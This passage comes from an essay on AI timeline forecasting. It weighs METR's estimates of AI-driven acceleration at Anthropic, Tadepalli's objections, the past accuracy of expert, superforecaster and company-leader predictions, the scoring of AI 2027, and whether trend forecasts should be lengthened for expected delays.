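| Present speed-up of coding | Judged from trials and surveys | 2 (Kokotajlo), with evidence from 1.04 to 4 |
| Speed-up needed for the Automated Coder | Judged | 20, or 32 in the full model |
| Growth of Anthropic's capabilities index | Measured, but sensitive to the analysis | 1.9 times the earlier rate, or 1.1 to 2.9 |
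| AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration | Judged | About 80% |

The speed-up of AI researchers is probably the most disputed of these. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and said that it gave little information about the overall risk. Thomas Kwa of METR tried a method that doesn't depend on what staff believe, using Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

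### Tadepalli's objections

Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's report, then became less comfortable with his position. He argues that automated AI research need not lead quickly to broad competence, and he disputes how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI.

Tadepalli's main alternative explanation for the acceleration is computing power for experiments. METR said faster growth in computing power for training wasn't a big part of the explanation, but it didn't rule out that for experiments. A model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that if Anthropic had expanded its computing power for experiments at twice the usual rate, its progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such an expansion is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing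 power. He expects computing power for experiments to explain roughly as much of the acceleration as AI does.

Tadepalli also finds the speed-ups that staff report implausible. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff reported speed-ups of up to 12 times by October, though METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli had earlier explained the whole acceleration with a sevenfold speed-up. He later calculated that a speed-up that large implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI models. He doubts that its researchers would agree.

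OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. The answers probably do understate the total, because they count only what newer models added to GPT-5.2, which was already useful.

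If the effects of AI and of extra computing power multiply, Tadepalli's figures give an acceleration of nearly 1.4. That matches METR's estimate for all developers but is well below the 1.9 for Anthropic. Tadepalli hasn't seen the redacted evidence, so METR's guess of 80% may rest on facts he couldn't consider. But the November forecasts use that guess almost as if it were a measurement, and he gives good reasons to use a wider range.

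Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 4 models caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. If AI-assisted research were already determining which company leads, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This is suggestive, but he concedes that DeepMind may still trail in its unreleased models.

Tadepalli suspects that people react more strongly to evidence for early dates than to evidence for late ones. The AI Futures Project's record doesn't clearly show this. In 2025 its dates moved later, and in 2026, when progress outran most forecasts, they moved earlier. But the November revision was far larger than the August one, and its biggest single source was a report about one company published five days earlier.

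## Have AI forecasts been too early or too late?

The longer record of AI forecasting is as mixed as the AI Futures Project's own. In the twentieth century, most people who predicted a date for human-level AI were far too early. Since 2022, researchers and professional forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, while the heads of AI companies have tended to promise advances a little earlier than they arrived.

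### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing expected that by 2000 computers would convince about 30% of judges that they were human. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Neither prediction came true on time. Driverless cars also arrived later than predicted, but the delay was shorter. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, three years later than Brin had predicted.

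*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. The most common prediction, made by 34% of the experts and 39% of the non-experts, was that AI was 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and they showed much the same spread as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise helped, and thought that anyone predicting when AI will arrive should be much less certain. They attributed the poor performance of experts largely to a lack of feedback, since human-level AI has never existed and forecasters don't find out how accurate they were in time to improve.

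All 15 failed predictions were too early, because a prediction that puts human-level AI too late can't fail until human-level AI arrives. Any list of failed dates compiled before then will make forecasters look too optimistic, whatever their real bias. The forecast that human-level AI is 20 years away also looks better now than it did in 2012. Someone who made it in 2010 was predicting a date around 2030, which is later than the AI Futures Project now expects.

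### Surveys of AI researchers

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which several groups of AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. The mean date for a 50% chance was 2081, because some people gave dates centuries away.

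A survey of AI researchers has run four times, in 2016 and every year from 2022 to 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2022, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median date for that 50% chance was 2047. The wording of the question matters even more than the year, a problem that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also raises. When the 2023 survey asked when AI would be able to fully automate every occupation, the median answer was 2116. An AI that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

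The same surveys also asked when AI would solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In 2023 researchers expected this to take 27 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. A repeat of the survey in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers, gave a median date of about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on the flow of fluids, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, the median forecast from less than two years earlier was about 28 years too late.

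Other groups did only slightly better on this question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. Todd, who thought of himself as bullish, gave 7% for December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted it. Schmidt did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

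### Superforecasters and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a tournament between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, made up of superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had clear answers, and the two groups had been equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress. Language models scored much higher than either group expected on three tests, of competition mathematics, general knowledge and long reading passages. The superforecasters underestimated AI more than the experts did, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

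Superforecasters do well on geopolitics partly by assuming that things will change less than the news suggests. That habit probably hurts them when they forecast fast exponential trends.

Todd joined the institute's panel in August 2025 and later compared his forecasts, and other people's, with what happened.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
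| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

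His forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecast was even further off. He did better on the time horizon, predicting six hours by the end of 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI had improved faster since 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. He often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the older slow one, but progress stayed on the fast trend. He had also misjudged how steady progress shows up in test scores. If scores grow exponentially, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will guess far too low. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

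His compromise between the two trends would have been sensible in many other fields, since longer records gave better forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's tests. Here it made his forecast less accurate, but only because the recent trend continued.

### Cotra's two forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, has published numerical forecasts based on trends. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a prediction she made on 14 January, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She predicted 24 hours in case the recent faster pace was real, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours.

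Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. Going from five hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, and this model had covered 1.3 of them within weeks. The confidence interval runs from 5.3 hours to 66, but METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In March Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year from 24 hours to over 100. Nobody may ever be able to score either forecast precisely, because METR would struggle to build enough tasks of that length.

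Ajeya Cotra had underestimated the pace of AI progress before. In 2020, at the foundation Open Philanthropy, she published a model that used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computation. The model's median was around 2050, and two years later she moved her own median to about 2040.

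A discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten attributes the model's error to one badly estimated input, the efficiency of training algorithms, which the model multiplied with trends in spending and the price of computing. The model used a halving time of two to three years for the computation needed to reach a given result. Later estimates for language models put the halving time nearer eight months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computation needed by a factor of four, while halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 180. This gap matters more than the comparisons with biology, which attracted most of the argument at the time.

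One commenter there suspects that social pressure also made such estimates too late, but says this is very hard to test. He used to believe that people predicted AI too early because they wanted to live to see it. Armstrong and Sotala tested a version of that idea in 2012 and found little support for it, as only 12 of 55 predictors put AI within five years of their own expected death.

### Company leaders

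The clearest examples of forecasts that were too early come from people who run AI companies or speak for the field. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had been graded by September. The only one that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, wrongly predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger also marks down Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said AI would be writing 90% of code that year.

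Amodei's 90% forecast was much closer than Musk's or Hinton's. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, agrees that the forecast hadn't come true on time, but says AI was probably already writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed. That looks consistent with Todd's finding that things company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

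Anthropic's official forecast is the most important one still open. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work for days or weeks on their own. Redwood Research made this forecast testable. Such a system should be able to automate AI research almost completely, along with most remote scientific work and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. Redwood's article put the chance that the forecast would succeed at about 6%.

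It also described what would have to happen for the forecast to come true. AI would make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September. It would fully automate research engineering by December and all AI research by February 2027.

Progress is behind that schedule. In August, Kokotajlo estimated only a twofold speed-up in coding. Anthropic's staff have since reported larger speed-ups, but in informal polls. Meeting the forecast would now require extraordinarily fast progress over the next few months.

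The sceptics also underestimated the pace of progress. Redwood Research extended METR's trend to the end of 2026 and got a horizon of 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80%. AI reached three hours at 80% in April, and by May the best model had reached about 16 hours at 50%. Lifland and colleagues now think that something close to what Anthropic described could well arrive before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026).

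If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2027, it would have taken about 33 months instead of the two years Anthropic forecast. That overrun ratio of 1.4 is ordinary, the same as for the median nuclear project. The error would also be much smaller than that of the 2047 forecast researchers gave in 2023. One miss would not prove much about the company's judgment. If Anthropic meant a 50% chance, which is the interpretation in the Redwood article, forecasts like this should fail half the time.

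### How *AI 2027* has scored

*AI 2027* gives month-by-month predictions, so people can grade it in detail. Lifland and Kokotajlo used a pace multiplier, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. For 2025, they got 0.65 by averaging over categories of prediction and 0.75 by averaging over individual predictions, though they trust the second figure less.

| Prediction | Scenario | Actual |
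|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| A leading AI company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The scenario described the path its writers thought most likely. Because delays have a longer tail than early arrivals, even a good scenario of this kind should usually score somewhat below one. The score also depends on which version of the forecast is used for comparison. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error.

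By July Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the overall figure to about 0.75, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 0.7 to 0.9. These are averages since April 2025, so a rising average means that recent progress was faster than the average. If the average was 0.65 over the first nine months and 0.8 over all sixteen, progress in 2026 ran at almost exactly the scenario's speed. A revised grading method could explain part of the change, but probably not most of it.

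The multiplier has a large effect on dates. *AI 2027* has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. With a multiplier of 0.65, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and with 0.9, between spring 2027 and spring 2028.

AI speed-up, which drives everything later in the *AI 2027* scenario, had by far the worst score in February, at 0.17. Critics took this to mean that the most important part of the forecast had failed. The blog Second Thoughts, which had made this criticism, published Kokotajlo's reply that the speed-up had grown about as fast as the scenario described, but from a lower starting point. His group, the AI Futures Project, wrote *AI 2027* before METR published the trial in which AI slowed developers down, and later decided that its speed-up figure for early 2025 had been too high.

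Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's November estimate for Anthropic puts AI speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Nine months earlier, that prediction had scored worst on the list. Neither score came from a direct measurement, so forecasters should be wary of relying much on either. Revenue is much easier to observe, and it has been ahead of the scenario at every check.

### Do measured abilities arrive early and products late?

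This record seems to suggest that AI's test scores beat experts' forecasts, while products and company plans slip. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* offers a plausible reason in its account of why many people pushed back their AGI forecasts in 2025. Developers had trained models on work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding, and hoped the gains would spread to messier work. Models became much better at the checkable work but improved less at the rest. That would raise test scores more than it improved products, because tests consist mostly of checkable work and products mostly do not.

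The pattern has several exceptions. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey about AI progress in 2025, which 421 people answered between the end of November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The respondents were probably following AI closely. Their combined forecasts of test scores were about right, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, though their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, at 88% by the end of 2025 against an actual 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the same survey. The respondents also underestimated the leading companies' revenue by a factor of about two and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

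Revenue is the biggest exception to the pattern. It depends on finished products and paying customers, yet people are buying AI faster than almost anyone predicted. Todd, who expected $225 billion across the leading companies by the end of 2026, may be the only one of these forecasters whose revenue figure was too high. Most people were right, though, to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

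Company plans sometimes hold as well, as OpenAI's did, by its own measurements, for its automated research intern.

Trend extrapolation has also produced a forecast that was about on time. People who extended scores on forecasting tests expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, thinks this has happened, and describes a founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Controlled comparisons are closer to a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points, and it had grown since late 2024, so extending only that stretch would have suggested that AI was falling behind.

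The choice of which forecasts to score also affects the result. AI Forecast Ledger looks for the most prominent predictions, and bold ones attract the most notice, so its four misses out of five are weak evidence of how accurate company leaders usually are. This is another case of the winner's curse. Surveys may also be skewed, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to work on it and perhaps to answer. That bias would make survey dates too early, so it can't explain why researchers' dates for mathematics were so late.

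Most of the scorecards also cover the same short period. AI improved faster than the long-run trend from 2024 onwards, so forecasts for mathematics, coding, time horizons and revenue missed in the same direction. Because these misses share a cause, they are closer to one surprise than to dozens, as with the energy forecasts that Meng and colleagues studied. The scorers are often forecasters themselves, including Todd and the AI Futures Project, though both have been fairly hard on their own predictions.

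Whether forecasts look too early or too late also depends on when they are scored. At the end of 2025, the survey's forecasts of test scores looked about right and progress was a third slower than *AI 2027* had predicted, so a forecaster might reasonably have moved their dates later. Ten months later, the results favoured the people who had expected the fastest progress.

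## Should a trend forecast be lengthened for expected delays?

Plans tend to run late, and AI forecasters disagree about whether that is a reason to push back a date they reached by extending a trend. Three of them debated this in writing in November 2023, and later events have partly tested their claims.

### Medians of four, 13 and 40 years

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, hosted the three-hour dialogue with Ajeya Cotra (then at Open Philanthropy), Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil (of the research group Epoch). Habryka asked when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people could do entirely remotely at the time of the dialogue. Kokotajlo's median forecast was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

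Cotra told Kokotajlo that his scenario made sense but that his timetable made little allowance for Hofstadter's law. Erdil said he had the same complaint about her timetable. Kokotajlo suspected that they disagreed about how to correct for delays. He would add about three years, while the other two seemed to multiply the whole forecast by some factor. Erdil confirmed that he would multiply, for AI or anything else, unless something specific to the field justified adding a fixed amount.

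Kokotajlo replied that Hofstadter's law is basically the planning fallacy, which affects people who forecast by imagining a series of steps rather than by extending a trend. He said nobody looks at a graph of Moore's law or solar power and halves its slope to allow for delays.

He applied the correction to his own forecast too. He thought the shortest forecasts of advanced AI come mostly from imagined steps and the longer ones mostly from trends. He could easily picture the steps being complete by 2025, so he doubled that two-year estimate and got 2027. In effect he also multiplied, but only the part of his thinking that resembled a plan. He was willing to add a few more years, but he found an extra 15 very implausible.

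Most of the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil came from Erdil's doubt about whether the trend leads to the AI being forecast at all, and had little to do with delays. Overrun ratios from past projects can't measure that doubt. Erdil gave a 50% chance that models based on computing power captured most of what mattered, and he said he would roughly agree with Cotra if he trusted them fully. If they missed something important, he saw no other clear path to such AI, so he fell back on long timescales. He gave a one-in-three chance that reaching it would take more than 75 years.

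Progress since then has been much closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Erdil's. Erdil had expected AI to take perhaps five years to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it took less than two. He had expected individual AI companies to earn around $30 billion a year within ten years, and that took less than three. About a year after the dialogue, he cut his median from 40 years to 30. Around the same time, Cotra wrote that AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks lasting a few hours.

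The one sequence of imagined steps in the dialogue ran late. As a thought experiment, Kokotajlo sketched a path on which researchers at the leading companies would be about twice as productive by late 2025. In August 2026 he estimated a twofold speed-up in coding. If the step was completed then, it took 33 months instead of about 22, an overrun ratio of 1.5. This is only a small piece of evidence, because he wrote the sketch hastily and later said it was faster than his median, but the delay is the kind his argument predicts.

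### Adding years or multiplying them

The choice between adding and multiplying matters far more for long forecasts than for short ones.

| Uncorrected wait | Add three years | Multiply by 1.5 | Multiply by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| 6 years | 9 years | 9 years | 12 years |
| 20 years | 23 years | 30 years | 40 years |

For Kokotajlo's two-year plan, adding three years would have been more cautious than multiplying by 1.5. The two methods give the same date when the original wait equals the years added divided by one less than the factor, which is six years in this case. For longer waits, multiplying gives the later date, and the gap grows with the length of the wait.

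Which form is right for a trend depends on what is wrong with the trend. Suppose that tests make current AI look four times as capable as it is, and always will. Four times is two doublings, so with a doubling time of four months every milestone arrives eight months later than the trend implies, whether it is near or far. In general:

delay = doubling time × log₂(overstatement)

That correction is additive. If the starting point is right but each doubling takes six months instead of four, going from a 16-hour time horizon to a month of work takes 20 months instead of 14, and going to three years of work takes 51 months instead of 34. Both waits are 1.5 times as long, so this correction is multiplicative.

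Multiplying the time in a trend forecast by 1.5 means predicting that future progress will be a third slower than the progress already measured. That could be true, but it requires evidence about the future rate. The general tendency of plans to run late isn't such evidence, because the measured rate already reflects past delays.

### Counting the same delay twice

Suppose a company planned to release a new generation of models every 8 months but actually took 12, and it needs four more generations to reach some goal. The company's plan implies 32 months, while extending its actual record gives 48.

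| Method | Time for four generations |
|---|---|
| Company's plan (8 months each) | 32 months |
| Plan × overrun ratio of 1.5 | 48 months |
| Trend in actual releases (12 months each) | 48 months |
| Trend × overrun ratio of 1.5 | 72 months |

The corrected plan and the uncorrected trend agree because they use the same information. Multiplying the trend's time per generation by 1.5 as well counts the delay twice, and it assumes that each generation will take 18 months when past ones took 12.

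Some correction is still reasonable if future delays will be worse than past ones. The right factor for a trend is then:

correction = future overrun ratio / overrun ratio already in the trend

If this company expects to overrun by 80% from now on because the remaining work is harder, its forecast is multiplied by 1.8 / 1.5, or 1.2, and becomes about 58 months. A forecaster who wants to lengthen a trend should be able to name a cause of delay that is new or growing. Late data centres may be one.

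The example also assumes that the trend records one company's delays. Most series in AI follow the best model available from any company, so if one company is late while another releases on time, the series shows no delay. The trend is then a fair guide to when some company will reach a milestone, but too optimistic about when a particular company will. OpenAI's March 2028 target is one company's plan, so extending an industry-wide trend to that date would not test it properly.

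A forecaster can also look for evidence that the trend's slope will change. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Fithian dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a human two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

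Fithian's result is a legitimate reason to expect slower growth, but progress has not slowed in the way it might suggest. The horizon grew from 3.6 minutes for one version of GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, which is almost six doublings. About three of those were on the easy stretch, so a doubling time fitted to that period alone could be too short for later periods. But in the nine months or so after GPT-5's release in August 2025, the best horizon rose to about 16 hours, which is a doubling every four months, all on the harder stretch.

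### From a test score to a working system

Kokotajlo's argument applies only to the part of a forecast that the trend covers. Extending METR's series gives a date for a result on METR's tests. Turning an AI that achieves that result into one a company can rely on may then take product design, integration and debugging, and an estimate of how long that work will take is a plan that could overrun.

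Cotra had expected agents that could do half-hour coding tasks to arrive at about the same time as an off-the-shelf agent that could book flights, reserve restaurants and shop for simple goods. The coding agents came sooner than she expected and the booking and shopping agent later. About a year after the dialogue, she wrote that she had once again overestimated how much use non-programmers would get from AI.

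This may be partly because companies rely on training models with work that a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. In one of METR's newer tests, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Even if a trend in checkable tasks continues for years, a forecaster may not be able to infer from it how fast models are improving at other tasks.

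Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, argued in 2025 that the second half of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a chain of estimated gaps between passing tests and doing the job, is subject to Hofstadter's law, which holds that work always takes longer than expected, even after allowing for the law.

The forecasters gave each gap a range of durations, but the ranges don't correct for optimism that affects all of them. Independent errors partly cancel when a simulation adds up the gaps. If every gap is really 1.5 times as long as estimated, though, the total will also be 1.5 times as long. By Kokotajlo's own reasoning, this half of the forecast should include an allowance for overruns, while the half that extends the trend should not.

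Newman also invoked Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If AI does 90% of AI research 100 times as fast, the research as a whole goes only about nine times as fast. Even if that 90% took no time, the whole would go only ten times as fast, because people would still do the other 10% at the old speed.

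Amdahl's law matters for forecasts that predict faster progress because AI will speed up its own development. It gives no reason to lengthen a plain extrapolation, which assumes only that progress continues at its past rate. In the dialogue, Kokotajlo thought that algorithms at OpenAI could improve about ten times faster with an AI that matched one of its remote engineers and thought ten times as fast. Cotra replied that ten times is a lot. By Amdahl's law, engineers who are ten times as fast can't produce a tenfold gain unless every part of the work speeds up or many copies of the AI work in parallel. Cotra expected the tenfold gain eventually, after companies had spent some time fitting the AI into their work and changing the work to suit it.

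Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the current value of p. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a human supervises. If that 26% took no human time and nothing else changed, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger because AI also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller because supervision takes time. The 26% is also uncertain because Anthropic calculates it partly from Claude's own ratings.

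The share of work that AI speeds up is also growing. If it rose from 90% to 99%, and AI still made that work 100 times as fast, the overall speed-up would rise from about nine times to about 50 times. The bottleneck is severe until AI can do almost everything, and then it disappears quickly. A forecaster who assumes the slow part stays the same size will give dates that are too late.

Research judgment may well be the slow part. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers, in interviews, still criticised their agents' judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model. But they said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's Anthropic report implies that AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year. That would require the human share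 of the work to shrink almost to nothing by then.

### How far tests overstate real work

In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap between test results and real work. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons like METR's, then compared these with the horizons that OpenAI and Google had found in their internal work.

At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizons for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively. Naam separately estimated that the best model available on 1 September had a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

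If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, the correction would be to add about 20 months to the forecast, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at four months each. Naam believes the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If it keeps widening, the delay will be longer for more distant milestones, so the correction should be closer to multiplicative.

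OpenAI's figures for the share of delegated research tasks that its agents finish without help look much better. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to them allows a comparison with Naam's figures and produces the last two rows of the table, with typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups.

| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
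| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this fit, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, close to the pace METR finds on its tests, but the horizon at 80% success barely changed. That would explain how Naam can report very slow progress from a company whose agents doubled their success rate on some tasks in seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that horizons at 80% were roughly a fifth as long as those at 50% in METR's original data. In OpenAI's October figures, they are about an eighth as long.

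The 80% estimates are fragile because they extend a curve from tasks lasting hours down to tasks lasting minutes. OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed. Its researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would exaggerate the improvement, or started delegating harder work, which would hide some of it.

Naam's essay discusses three objections to his comparison, including that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. Any conversion from the index is doubtful at this level, because METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours and Naam's September figure is well above that.

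Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and METR says that much of the evidence it saw there had several plausible interpretations. But a lead alone would not explain the 33-fold gap, which is between test scores and real work for the same OpenAI models. Anthropic's models would also have to do more real work than OpenAI's at the same test score. That is possible, since Anthropic may tune its models less to tests.

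The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR builds its tasks to be solvable, but researchers sometimes give an agent a task that nobody could complete as described. If 15% of delegated tasks were like this, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to score 80% overall, but on only 59% of them to score 50%. An agent could then improve a great deal while its 80% horizon hardly changed, which is the pattern in the table. The low figure would be a poor guide to how fast AI is improving, though it would still be meaningful, since real jobs also include badly specified work and a good employee notices it.

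A forecaster shouldn't simply add Naam's 20 months to a published date, because some forecasts already allow for the gap between METR's tasks and real work. Kokotajlo required a one-year horizon at 80% success for the Automated Coder partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. A work year is about 2,000 hours, and dividing by 33 to apply Naam's correction gives about 60 hours, or a week and a half. If an AI that reliably completes a week and a half of real work would be enough, Kokotajlo's requirement already includes the correction, and adding 20 months would count the gap twice.

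### Do unknown factors lengthen a forecast or widen it?

Many people add time to a forecast for problems they can't yet name. A commenter on the dialogue defended this habit from experience in civil engineering and consumer products, where surprises are mostly obstacles, but conceded that surprises in solar power and computing seem to have been balanced or even helpful. Another comment argued that unknown factors, unlike the planning fallacy, should make a forecaster give more probability to early dates as well as late ones, and that many people add it only to the late ones.

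Suppose a forecaster's median is five years away and the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution. Increasing the spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) from 0.5 to 1 has these effects:

| | Spread of 0.5 | Spread of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within two years | 3% | 18% |
| Median wait | 5 years | 5 years |
| Chance of a wait over 12 years | 4% | 19% |
| Average wait | 5.7 years | 8.2 years |

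The chances of an early and a late outcome rise about equally, and the median stays where it is. The average moves two and a half years later, because only the late side has a long tail. So two forecasters can accept the same new uncertainty but disagree about whether it lengthens the forecast, if one uses the average and the other uses the median.

In the dialogue, Cotra argued that when the question is whether something will take four years or more, doubt about any detail pushes the answer towards more, with little room to push it the other way. Erdil asked why that wouldn't apply to 20 years too. She thought it might, but said there are many more examples of big, difficult changes across society taking 20 years than four. Her argument works well against a date that depends on everything going right, but less well against a median, which already has half of the probability after it. Kokotajlo's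 four years was a median that he had reached by doubling a shorter plan.

About a year after the dialogue, Kokotajlo wrote that large new models had arrived more slowly in 2024 than he had expected, apparently because companies were running out of training text. But performance on the tests he considered most important had improved faster than he expected. His median stayed at 2027.

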